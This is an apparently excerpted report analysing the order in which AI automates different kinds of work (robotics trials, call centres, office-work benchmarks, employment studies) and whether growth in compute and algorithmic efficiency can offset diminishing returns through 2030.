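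This conclusion is closer to accepting the traditional sequence than to rejecting it. It can be reconciled with Erdil's forecast, made a few months earlier, that scientific reasoning would be automated early, if the forecast is about tasks and this conclusion is about whole jobs. AI might do a biologist's statistics years before it can run the laboratory. The medical example applies less to AI research, which involves long projects and coordination with colleagues but no tissue samples.

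Restrepo's model suggests how far the argument about value might hold once AI can do science. If compute grows at a rate g_Q and AI does both production and research, output grows at

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β),

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Science then accounts for 1/(1 + β) of growth, which is half if β is 1 and a quarter if β is 3. Erdil and Barnett are therefore right, in this model, as long as β is above 1. But Restrepo also finds that an economy whose science lags behind what its resources could support should put extra compute into research first and shift it towards production later. The more valuable use of AI over the long run need not be the first one.

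Erdil and Barnett have since acted on their argument by founding Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI. Its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, gave the goal as "the full automation of the economy". A later essay from the company, *The future of AI is already written*, treats that outcome as more or less inevitable. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that developers can still choose which kinds of AI to build. Epoch AI has taken up the question that Erdil and Barnett thought secondary, and now lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

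Forecasters who expect AI research to be automated first can accept nearly all of the argument about value, because AI companies decide what to automate and their priorities may differ from the economy's. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* makes this case. Between 2019 and 2023, models got better at almost everything at once because developers trained them on broad data from the internet. Now developers choose the tasks and build training environments for them, and their best staff have growing reason to work on skills that speed up AI research. Models sold to the public might therefore perform far below their potential at other work for a year or two. AI researchers would see their jobs change gradually, while teachers and novelists would notice little change until developers turned to their work, which would then change a great deal in a short time.

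## Is routine work being automated before expert work?

AI has mostly not become able to do routine work before expert work. In February 2026 no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, and within months AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. There is less evidence about what employers have adopted, and it is more mixed. Call centres have cut staff a little, factories are still trying robots out, and the office workers most exposed to AI include programmers as well as data-entry clerks.

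### Robots at work in early 2026

In the Epoch AI report *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks. They counted only machines that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which follow a script or a remote operator's commands.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
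| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting keys and other small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

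People with little training do most of these tasks every day, so routineness alone probably doesn't explain why some are in production and others are still in early research. Rivière and Denain argue that robots succeed where someone controls the surroundings or where small errors do no harm. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A job that is routine for a person, such as cleaning kitchens, can also present a machine with a new situation every time, because no two dirty kitchens are alike.

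Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, works in easier conditions. It stows and retrieves items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area that people don't enter, and requests help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

The grade for laundry depends on how the task is defined. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough to accept. Rivière and Denain still put laundry no higher than "validated in the laboratory", because their task includes jeans, sweaters and sheets. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which its robots fold at a tenth of human speed or less.

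Most of these demonstrations take a lot of human preparation. A roboticist who devised a set of hard household tasks told Scientific American that a person first guides the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model then learns from the recordings. The roboticist also admitted to having "wildly underestimated" what simple robots with cameras could learn this way. But a robot that has learned to open one lock may not be able to open another, and Rivière and Denain consider this lack of transfer the main obstacle to wider use. Slowness matters less, because a robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work.

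Older machines fit the traditional sequence better. A welding arm on a car line repeats the same joint thousands of times, and factories could automate that job without AI because it never varied. Some of the most routine physical work had therefore already been automated before the period these forecasts cover, and much of what remained needed a person's eyes and hands.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

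In November 2026 Google DeepMind tested humanoid robots on a job that factory workers still do by hand. The robots ran on a new model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced as the company's most capable for controlling movement from images and instructions. The trial took place on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Apollo 2 robots, made by the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in designated containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a separate model kept track of the whole job. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, and the partners call the project a proof of concept.

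The Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, who credited a few weeks of additional training for a marked improvement and said the robots lost little performance when they moved to the real line. 宋 adds that the companies did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran.

Without those details, the 96% figure is hard to interpret. If it applies to each bracket and errors are independent, a container of 20 brackets would be entirely correct only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per bracket, it would be correct 98% of the time. If the figure applies to whole containers, the robots are much closer to being useful.

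The same model's success rates varied far more in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, gives rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 92% for an earlier model in the series at unscrewing a light bulb but 36% at screwing one in, though a person would hardly think of those as different skills.

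### General models in control of robots

Humans did much less preparation for a simulated test reported in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the task in 61 of the 100 scenes.

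That is a strong result for a model whose training didn't include those rooms, but the robot was simulated, so a dropped plate would not break.

Performance also depends on how much of the robot's control the language model handles. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated test, in which four leading general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but failed because it held the pot awkwardly, then succeeded once the instruction mentioned the handles.

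These abilities are improving so fast that the February grades may already be too low. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places. Playground projects that, if this pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months is a short period to project from, and the firm gains from interest in the field because it evaluates robot models for their developers. It also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

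Employers have adopted humanoid robots much more slowly than manufacturers have shipped them. 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that worldwide shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Production accounted for less than a fifth of their use, and research and education for more than 60%.

### Call centres

If routine work is being automated first, the effect should be clearest in clerical work, which can be automated without robots. Call centres are a good test because chatbots do similar work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers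 who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

A fall of 5.3% in under three years is roughly 2% a year. Call centres usually lose far more staff than that through ordinary turnover, so an employer could shrink this fast by leaving some vacancies unfilled. The fall follows ten years of growth, but the occupation doesn't seem to be disappearing.

The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that contact centres and business-process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by the industry association's count. The two findings are compatible because the association counts bookkeeping and other back-office work as well as calls, its figure covers a single year, and work can move to a cheaper country while the world total falls. Wages may matter too, since a chatbot that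 costs less than an operator in Ohio may not cost less than an operator in Manila once the employer has paid to install it and correct its mistakes.

So far, AI has reduced employment in a routine clerical job but has not come close to eliminating it. This fits the first step of the traditional sequence only if AI has affected expert work less, and the evidence gives little support for that.

### Whole pieces of office work

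*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, compares AI with people on complete pieces of paid work instead of exam questions. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, including customer service representatives, lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compare the AI's document, spreadsheet or slides with an expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

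The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as product animations, architectural drawings, small games and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Developers have released several generations of agents since then, so this figure doesn't show what current agents can do.

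The gap between two results from the same autumn, nearly half on GDPval and one in forty on freelance projects, is still informative. A GDPval task comes with the files it needs and usually requires a document. A freelance project requires a finished product, often in several formats, and agents failed many of them because of corrupt files, missing parts or amateurish design. Clients had paid a median of $200 for these projects, so the work that AI failed at was not especially prestigious. In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable work and judged the tasks "too self-contained to indicate full automation".

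### Employment in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) looked for effects of AI on jobs in the United States in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic. They rated each occupation's exposure by combining what language models could in principle do with what people use Claude for at work. Computer programmers ranked highest, with 75% of their tasks covered. Customer service representatives and data-entry workers (67%) were also near the top. About 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, had no measurable exposure.

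That list mixes one of the better-paid occupations with two routine clerical ones, and the jobs at the bottom are largely physical. This doesn't fit the expectation that AI would start with low-paid work. But the ranking depends on who uses Claude, which is especially popular with programmers.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. But they found signs that people aged 22 to 25 were having more trouble entering exposed occupations. They started such jobs at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

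*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a clearer effect in payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after controlling for shocks to individual firms, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The decline affected both young software developers and customer service workers. If AI caused it, the effect depended more on workers' experience than on whether their work was routine or expert. Employers may also have been correcting for the hiring boom of 2021, which was strongest in technology.

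### What researchers expected

AI researchers gave their own forecast of the sequence in 2016, when the research group AI Impacts helped to survey 352 of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. For each task, respondents estimated when AI would have an even chance of being able to do it. The table adds the median number of years to 2016 and compares the resulting date with what happened.

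| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not by February 2026 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | Unclear; call centres still employ about 95% of their peak staff |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
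| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | 2026 for the proofs |

Some of the actual dates are judgement calls, because nobody ran the survey's tests exactly as described. The Putnam date is based on DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. Each researcher also estimated dates for only a few tasks, so the medians come from small samples.

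The researchers correctly predicted the order of the four written tasks, which was code, essays, contest mathematics and then research. Their dates were too late by three years for the two easier tasks and by 25 and 33 years for the two harder ones, so tasks they had spread over 35 years arrived within about five. They were wrong about the order of the two routine jobs, laundry and telephone banking, which they had put at or near the front. They expected laundry first, but every other task has come before it, except perhaps telephone banking. Moravec's paradox roughly explains the result for laundry, but not for telephone banking.

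Later surveys moved many dates earlier, but their forecasts for software were still too late. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download a language model and fine-tune it. Coding agents could do both tasks well before 2028.

### Which principle fits the order best?

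Routineness predicts the order in which tasks are automated within one kind of work, but not between kinds. Robots could fold identical towels before mixed laundry, and AI could write short programs before long ones. Across the whole economy, routineness is a very poor guide, since it wrongly implies that laundry and telephone banking would be automated decades before research mathematics.

Whether work is physical better predicts when it will be automated, because most manual work has come late. But autonomous lorries haul ore in remote mines and robot arms pick groceries and books in warehouses, while in 2025 AI agents still failed at nearly all desk-based freelance projects. The obstacle seems to be contact with varied objects where small errors matter, which is a much narrower category than physical work.

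Availability of data explains why AI could write essays early, as the internet is full of them, and why robots came late. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that the speed of further progress in robotics depends partly on good training data. Call centres don't fit this explanation well, because they have recorded their calls for years but telephone work has not been automated as quickly as programming. The language models at the top of Playground's index don't fit it well either, because their developers trained them mainly for other things.

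Ease of checking fits the pattern best, provided it means how easily a computer can score an attempt and let the system try again. Programs and formal proofs meet this condition almost perfectly, and AI has gone furthest there. A folded shirt is easy to judge, but a robot has to make every attempt in real time. Navigation is an exception among physical skills, and it helps support this explanation because developers can run the trials on a computer. Rivière and Denain note that what robots learn about navigation in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably than what they learn about handling objects. Telephone calls are hard to score because a caller may hang up satisfied with a wrong answer.

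Essays still count against this principle, because AI learned to write them when no computer could mark them well. The most likely explanation is that plentiful text gave models moderate skill at many tasks, and easy checking then improved some of those skills much further. However, code and mathematics have both advantages, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. None of this applies directly to adoption, because employers also care about the consequences of an error and who is responsible for it. That may be why call centres have shrunk by 5% rather than by half.

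A fair test would compare two kinds of office work with equally good records, one that a computer can check, such as reconciling accounts, and one that it can't, such as handling complaints. If AI reached the level of experienced staff in both at about the same time, data would look like a better explanation than ease of checking. Robots could provide a second test. Suppose a company trained robots on recordings of a great many people cooking and cleaning. If the robots could then work in unfamiliar kitchens without practising in simulation or repeating each task thousands of times, ease of checking would have mattered less than it now appears to. If they still failed, while simulated practice kept improving them, the case for ease of checking would be much stronger.

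## Can growth in compute and efficiency offset diminishing returns?

Each improvement in AI tends to need more compute than the last, whichever tasks AI masters first. Progress can still stay steady if effective compute multiplies fast enough. The growth rate required depends on how progress is measured, because the same advance can look tiny in exam scores but enormous in the length of job a model can finish.

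### Why equal gains need multiplied compute

Scaling laws for language models usually predict loss. The model reads a text and, before each token (a word or part of one), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the correct token typically had a probability of about 14%. In its simplest form the law is

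L = E + A / C^a,

where L is loss, C is training compute, and researchers fit the constants E, A and a to the results of existing models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word of a text. More compute reduces only the second term, the excess loss.

To divide the excess loss by m, a developer needs m^(1/a) times the compute. The table shows the compute required for an illustrative a of 0.1 and a current excess loss of 1. The last column assumes that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, as the estimates of Genewein and colleagues imply.

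| Fall in excess loss | Compute, as a multiple of the row above | Compute, as a multiple of today's | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5 months |
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 6 months |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | 3.8 | 35 | 7 months |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 4.7 | 165 | 8 months |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 6.2 | 1,024 | 9 months |

The last reduction uses about 460 times as much additional compute as the first but takes less than twice as long. Exponential growth in compute therefore offsets most but not all of the diminishing returns in this example.

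The way knowledge is spread through text is probably why returns shrink but don't stop. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post about the limits of scaling, explains that the world contains a huge number of things that are each rare. After a model has learned what appears once every hundred billion tokens, it can improve only by learning what appears once every trillion.

### How small errors limit long tasks

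Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Length completed 99% of the time |
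|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | Less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to have nearly stopped on a single-step test while task length is still growing steadily. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every year, starting from a single step, its accuracy per step rises by 21 percentage points in the first year, 13 in the second, 8 in the third, 4 in the fourth and 2 in the fifth.

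When errors are rare, the formula implies that a tenfold increase in task length requires a tenfold cut in errors. If errors fell as slowly as the excess loss in the first table, that cut would take ten billion times the compute. They have evidently fallen much faster. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year, which implies that horizons grew roughly with its square root, so a tenfold longer horizon took about 100 times as much effective compute. This figure is rough because METR measures task length by how long humans take, not by the number of steps, and because horizons have since grown faster.

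### Do steps fail independently?

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, whatever happened before, and that a model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without a chain of reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

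Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models had made mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. Larger models were also affected by earlier errors, but reasoning models were not. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Treating errors as independent is therefore a better approximation for the models that companies now use as agents than for older ones.

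Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a related model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

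According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 14 to 18 months after they reach 50%, rather than about a year after, as Ord's model implies.

Ord now thinks instead that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that we cannot infer this from curves of success against task length. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, its average failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, most of the remaining attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to 1.5% even though no task has become easier.

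Zhao then gave two small open models short chains of arithmetic and chains twice as long that began with the same steps. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. This is equivalent to the error rate per step rising from 0.6% to 1.4%. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. The other model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.

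So a model's p is not fixed. It can fall as a task gets longer, which makes the formula too optimistic, while an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. The figures 69 and 693 are therefore not reliable forecasts for real work, but a test of short questions can still miss a large improvement on long tasks.

### Have the models run out, or the tests?

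Two papers from late 2025 inferred diminishing returns from that kind of test. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) used MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve of scores against training compute, anchored to two models. The curve levels off near 95%, and on it a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI.

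An S-shaped curve must level off somewhere, but two anchor points aren't enough to determine where. Shukla got similar results with several other families of curves, but those named in the paper all level off too. Exam scores also can't exceed 100%, and some of the questions may have wrong or ambiguous answers.

The gains in Shukla's figures also look larger when measured by error rate. On the curve, a score of 90% takes about 10^25 FLOP and 95% takes 5.6 times as much, so that increase in compute halves the errors. With effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year, a developer could reach that level in less than nine months. If steps in a long task behaved like exam questions, halving the errors would double the length of task a model completes half the time.

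*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares yearly gains on the older MMLU exam with spending. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence that progress comes from ever larger inputs rather than from AI improving itself. But a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, however much its developer spends. The spending totals also draw on data from firms that track investment in AI companies, so they probably include much more than research on better models.

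El Louadi also presents a smooth fall in loss from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that progress never accelerated. But the curve is calculated by applying a scaling law to the growth of training compute, so it would have been smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself.

Scores on the easier exams flattened because those exams were too easy to measure further progress, and models kept improving on harder tests. In the same month, Epoch AI (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had set a record on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, scoring 38% on the three easier tiers and 19% on the hardest. Progress had also sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's later study of acceleration, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

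El Louadi's point about inputs is stronger than the exam scores used to support it, because companies are paying far more for each generation of models. A better measure of diminishing returns would be the factor by which effective compute must grow to halve the error rate, on tests where models still score well below the maximum. If that factor kept rising across many kinds of work, the models would be approaching a limit. Combining tests of different difficulty into one scale, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, also helps, because the scale can still measure progress after any one exam has become too easy.

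### How quickly the inputs grow

Genewein and colleagues consider three growth factors: compute per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The trend in compute per dollar goes back six decades, but the trend in spending goes back only one. Together, these two trends are consistent with the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Algorithms may be improving faster than Genewein and colleagues' threefold annual rate, since one recent estimate for modern models is sixfold a year.

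Suppose the next stage needs 100 times more effective compute, which on the rough calculation above would buy a tenfold longer time horizon. The waiting time is

t = ln(100) / ln(g),

where g is the annual growth in effective compute.

| What continues | Time if algorithms gain 3-fold a year | Time if they gain 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
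| Hardware and algorithms | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Hardware, with algorithms at half their usual pace | 4.8 years | 3.5 years |
| Hardware alone | 11.4 years | 11.4 years |

Better algorithms affect the times in this table most. At the threefold rate, the wait grows by little more than a year if investment stops growing, and by another eight years if algorithmic progress stops as well. The same times apply to every further hundredfold increase, so stages that are equally far apart in orders of magnitude arrive at equal intervals. If each stage needed a larger multiple than the last, the intervals would lengthen.

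The hardware factor may be too high for the biggest systems. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 machines and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. Compute per dollar therefore grew by a factor of only 1.26 a year, and at this rate hardware alone would take 20 years to supply the hundredfold increase. Part of the reason could be the price of chips rather than their design, since most of the spending goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high, according to Epoch AI.

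Growth in compute and efficiency has stayed steady because people kept putting more effort into it. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Diminishing returns therefore affect the inputs to AI as well as AI itself.

Using existing abilities has become cheaper even faster than these factors suggest. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023, and another in which it has fallen 13-fold. Competition between suppliers explains some of this. Cheaper access helps only with work that some model can already do, so reaching a new stage still requires better models.

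### How much training compute could 2030 bring?

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each potential obstacle would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can gather 10% to 40% of the relevant supply. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

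| Obstacle | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several American sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the delay that remains no matter how many chips a company has. Training updates a model many times in sequence, and each update requires a pass through all the model's layers and back. A company can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount this makes training less efficient. The main limits on chip supply are advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and the supply of fast memory.

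By the study's conversion, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use the equivalent of about 22 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest site in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data would have the equivalent of 3.7 million in January 2028. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace one site would reach 22 million in mid-2029. Plans for July 2026 to January 2028 imply doubling only about every ten months, which would delay this until early 2030. A company could reach that total sooner by linking several sites, so the 2024 estimate still looks reasonable.

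A training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would be 7.2 orders of magnitude short of GATE's central threshold of 10^36.5 effective FLOP for automating every task. Better algorithms or extra inference would have to make up the difference. Algorithms alone would take about 15 years from the model's 2025 starting point if their efficiency tripled each year, or 9 years if it grew sixfold. Full automation would then come between 2034 and 2040, or earlier if training runs kept growing after 2030.

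In GATE, inference can also contribute a factor of up to 316, which would bring the range forward to between 2031 and 2035. However, the model by default caps software progress at 10,000 times the 2025 level, which would prevent this. Even with software and inference both contributing their maximum, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be five times too small.

AI would automate most tasks much sooner than the last one. The next table applies GATE's formula to a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run in 2030, assuming five years of algorithmic gains and a FLOP gap of six orders of magnitude.

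| Algorithmic gains | Extra inference | Effective compute (FLOP) | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | None | 10^31.7 | 28% |
| 6-fold a year | None | 10^33.2 | 50% |
| 3-fold a year | Maximum | 10^34.2 | 65% |
| 6-fold a year | Maximum | 10^35.7 | 88% |

The two lower rows show what AI could do if cost hardly mattered. Maximum inference uses 100,000 times the usual compute for each task, so few employers could afford it.

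The threshold of 10^36.5 FLOP may well be too high. Models were already doing more programming in 2025 than GATE's default settings suggest they could. The threshold also comes from estimates based on brains and evolution, which are weak evidence of how efficiently a future algorithm could learn. At 10^33 FLOP, the lowest threshold GATE allows, better algorithms could close the gap in 5 to 8 years instead of 9 to 15. The higher threshold is also for the hardest task in the economy. AI might need far less compute to automate AI research, which is the most important stage on the third view.

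A threshold of 10^41, the highest GATE allows, would delay the date to between 2040 and 2050 even with steady algorithmic progress. The supply of compute by 2030 is therefore much easier to forecast than the stage of AI progress it will make possible.

### The case for a slowdown

Chip sales are the strongest evidence that growth in compute has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

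Genewein and colleagues' factors for hardware and investment multiply to 3.75, well above 2.5. With threefold annual algorithmic gains, effective compute would take 2.3 years to grow a hundredfold at the lower rate, instead of 1.9. Leading companies can avoid this modest delay for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's running list of its research, *AI scaling*. If their combined compute grew fourfold a year from a 25% share while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it within three years, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world's.

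The amount of work chips can do is also growing faster than their raw computing power. According to the same list, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Demand seems to be growing even faster, so a company may have to choose between using its chips to serve customers and using them to train a better model.

Construction times could slow the growth in compute further. In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A very large data centre takes two to three years to build. A new chip factory, which the company might need once its investment reaches $300 billion, takes four to five. Investors will probably want to see returns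 from one project before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. On these assumptions, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030.

So far companies have built faster than the forecast implies. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI later found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. The forecast started with OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but by November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. However, the longest delays in the forecast come from chip factories, and companies have not yet reached the scale at which those delays would matter most. Money may become the tighter limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of five large technology companies was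 on course to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much growth in training compute would slow if funding stopped growing. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would have to cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 to stay on trend. According to the post, a $770 billion system is unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without growth in funding, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years.

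Commenters on the post agree that growth will slow but dispute how much. One expects chip production to keep expanding and puts the later growth rate at 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Another expects chipmakers' profit margins to shrink, so that each dollar buys more compute for a time. Revenue matters more than either, because the argument depends on investors losing patience, and the leading AI companies' revenue was growing about eightfold a year in early 2026.

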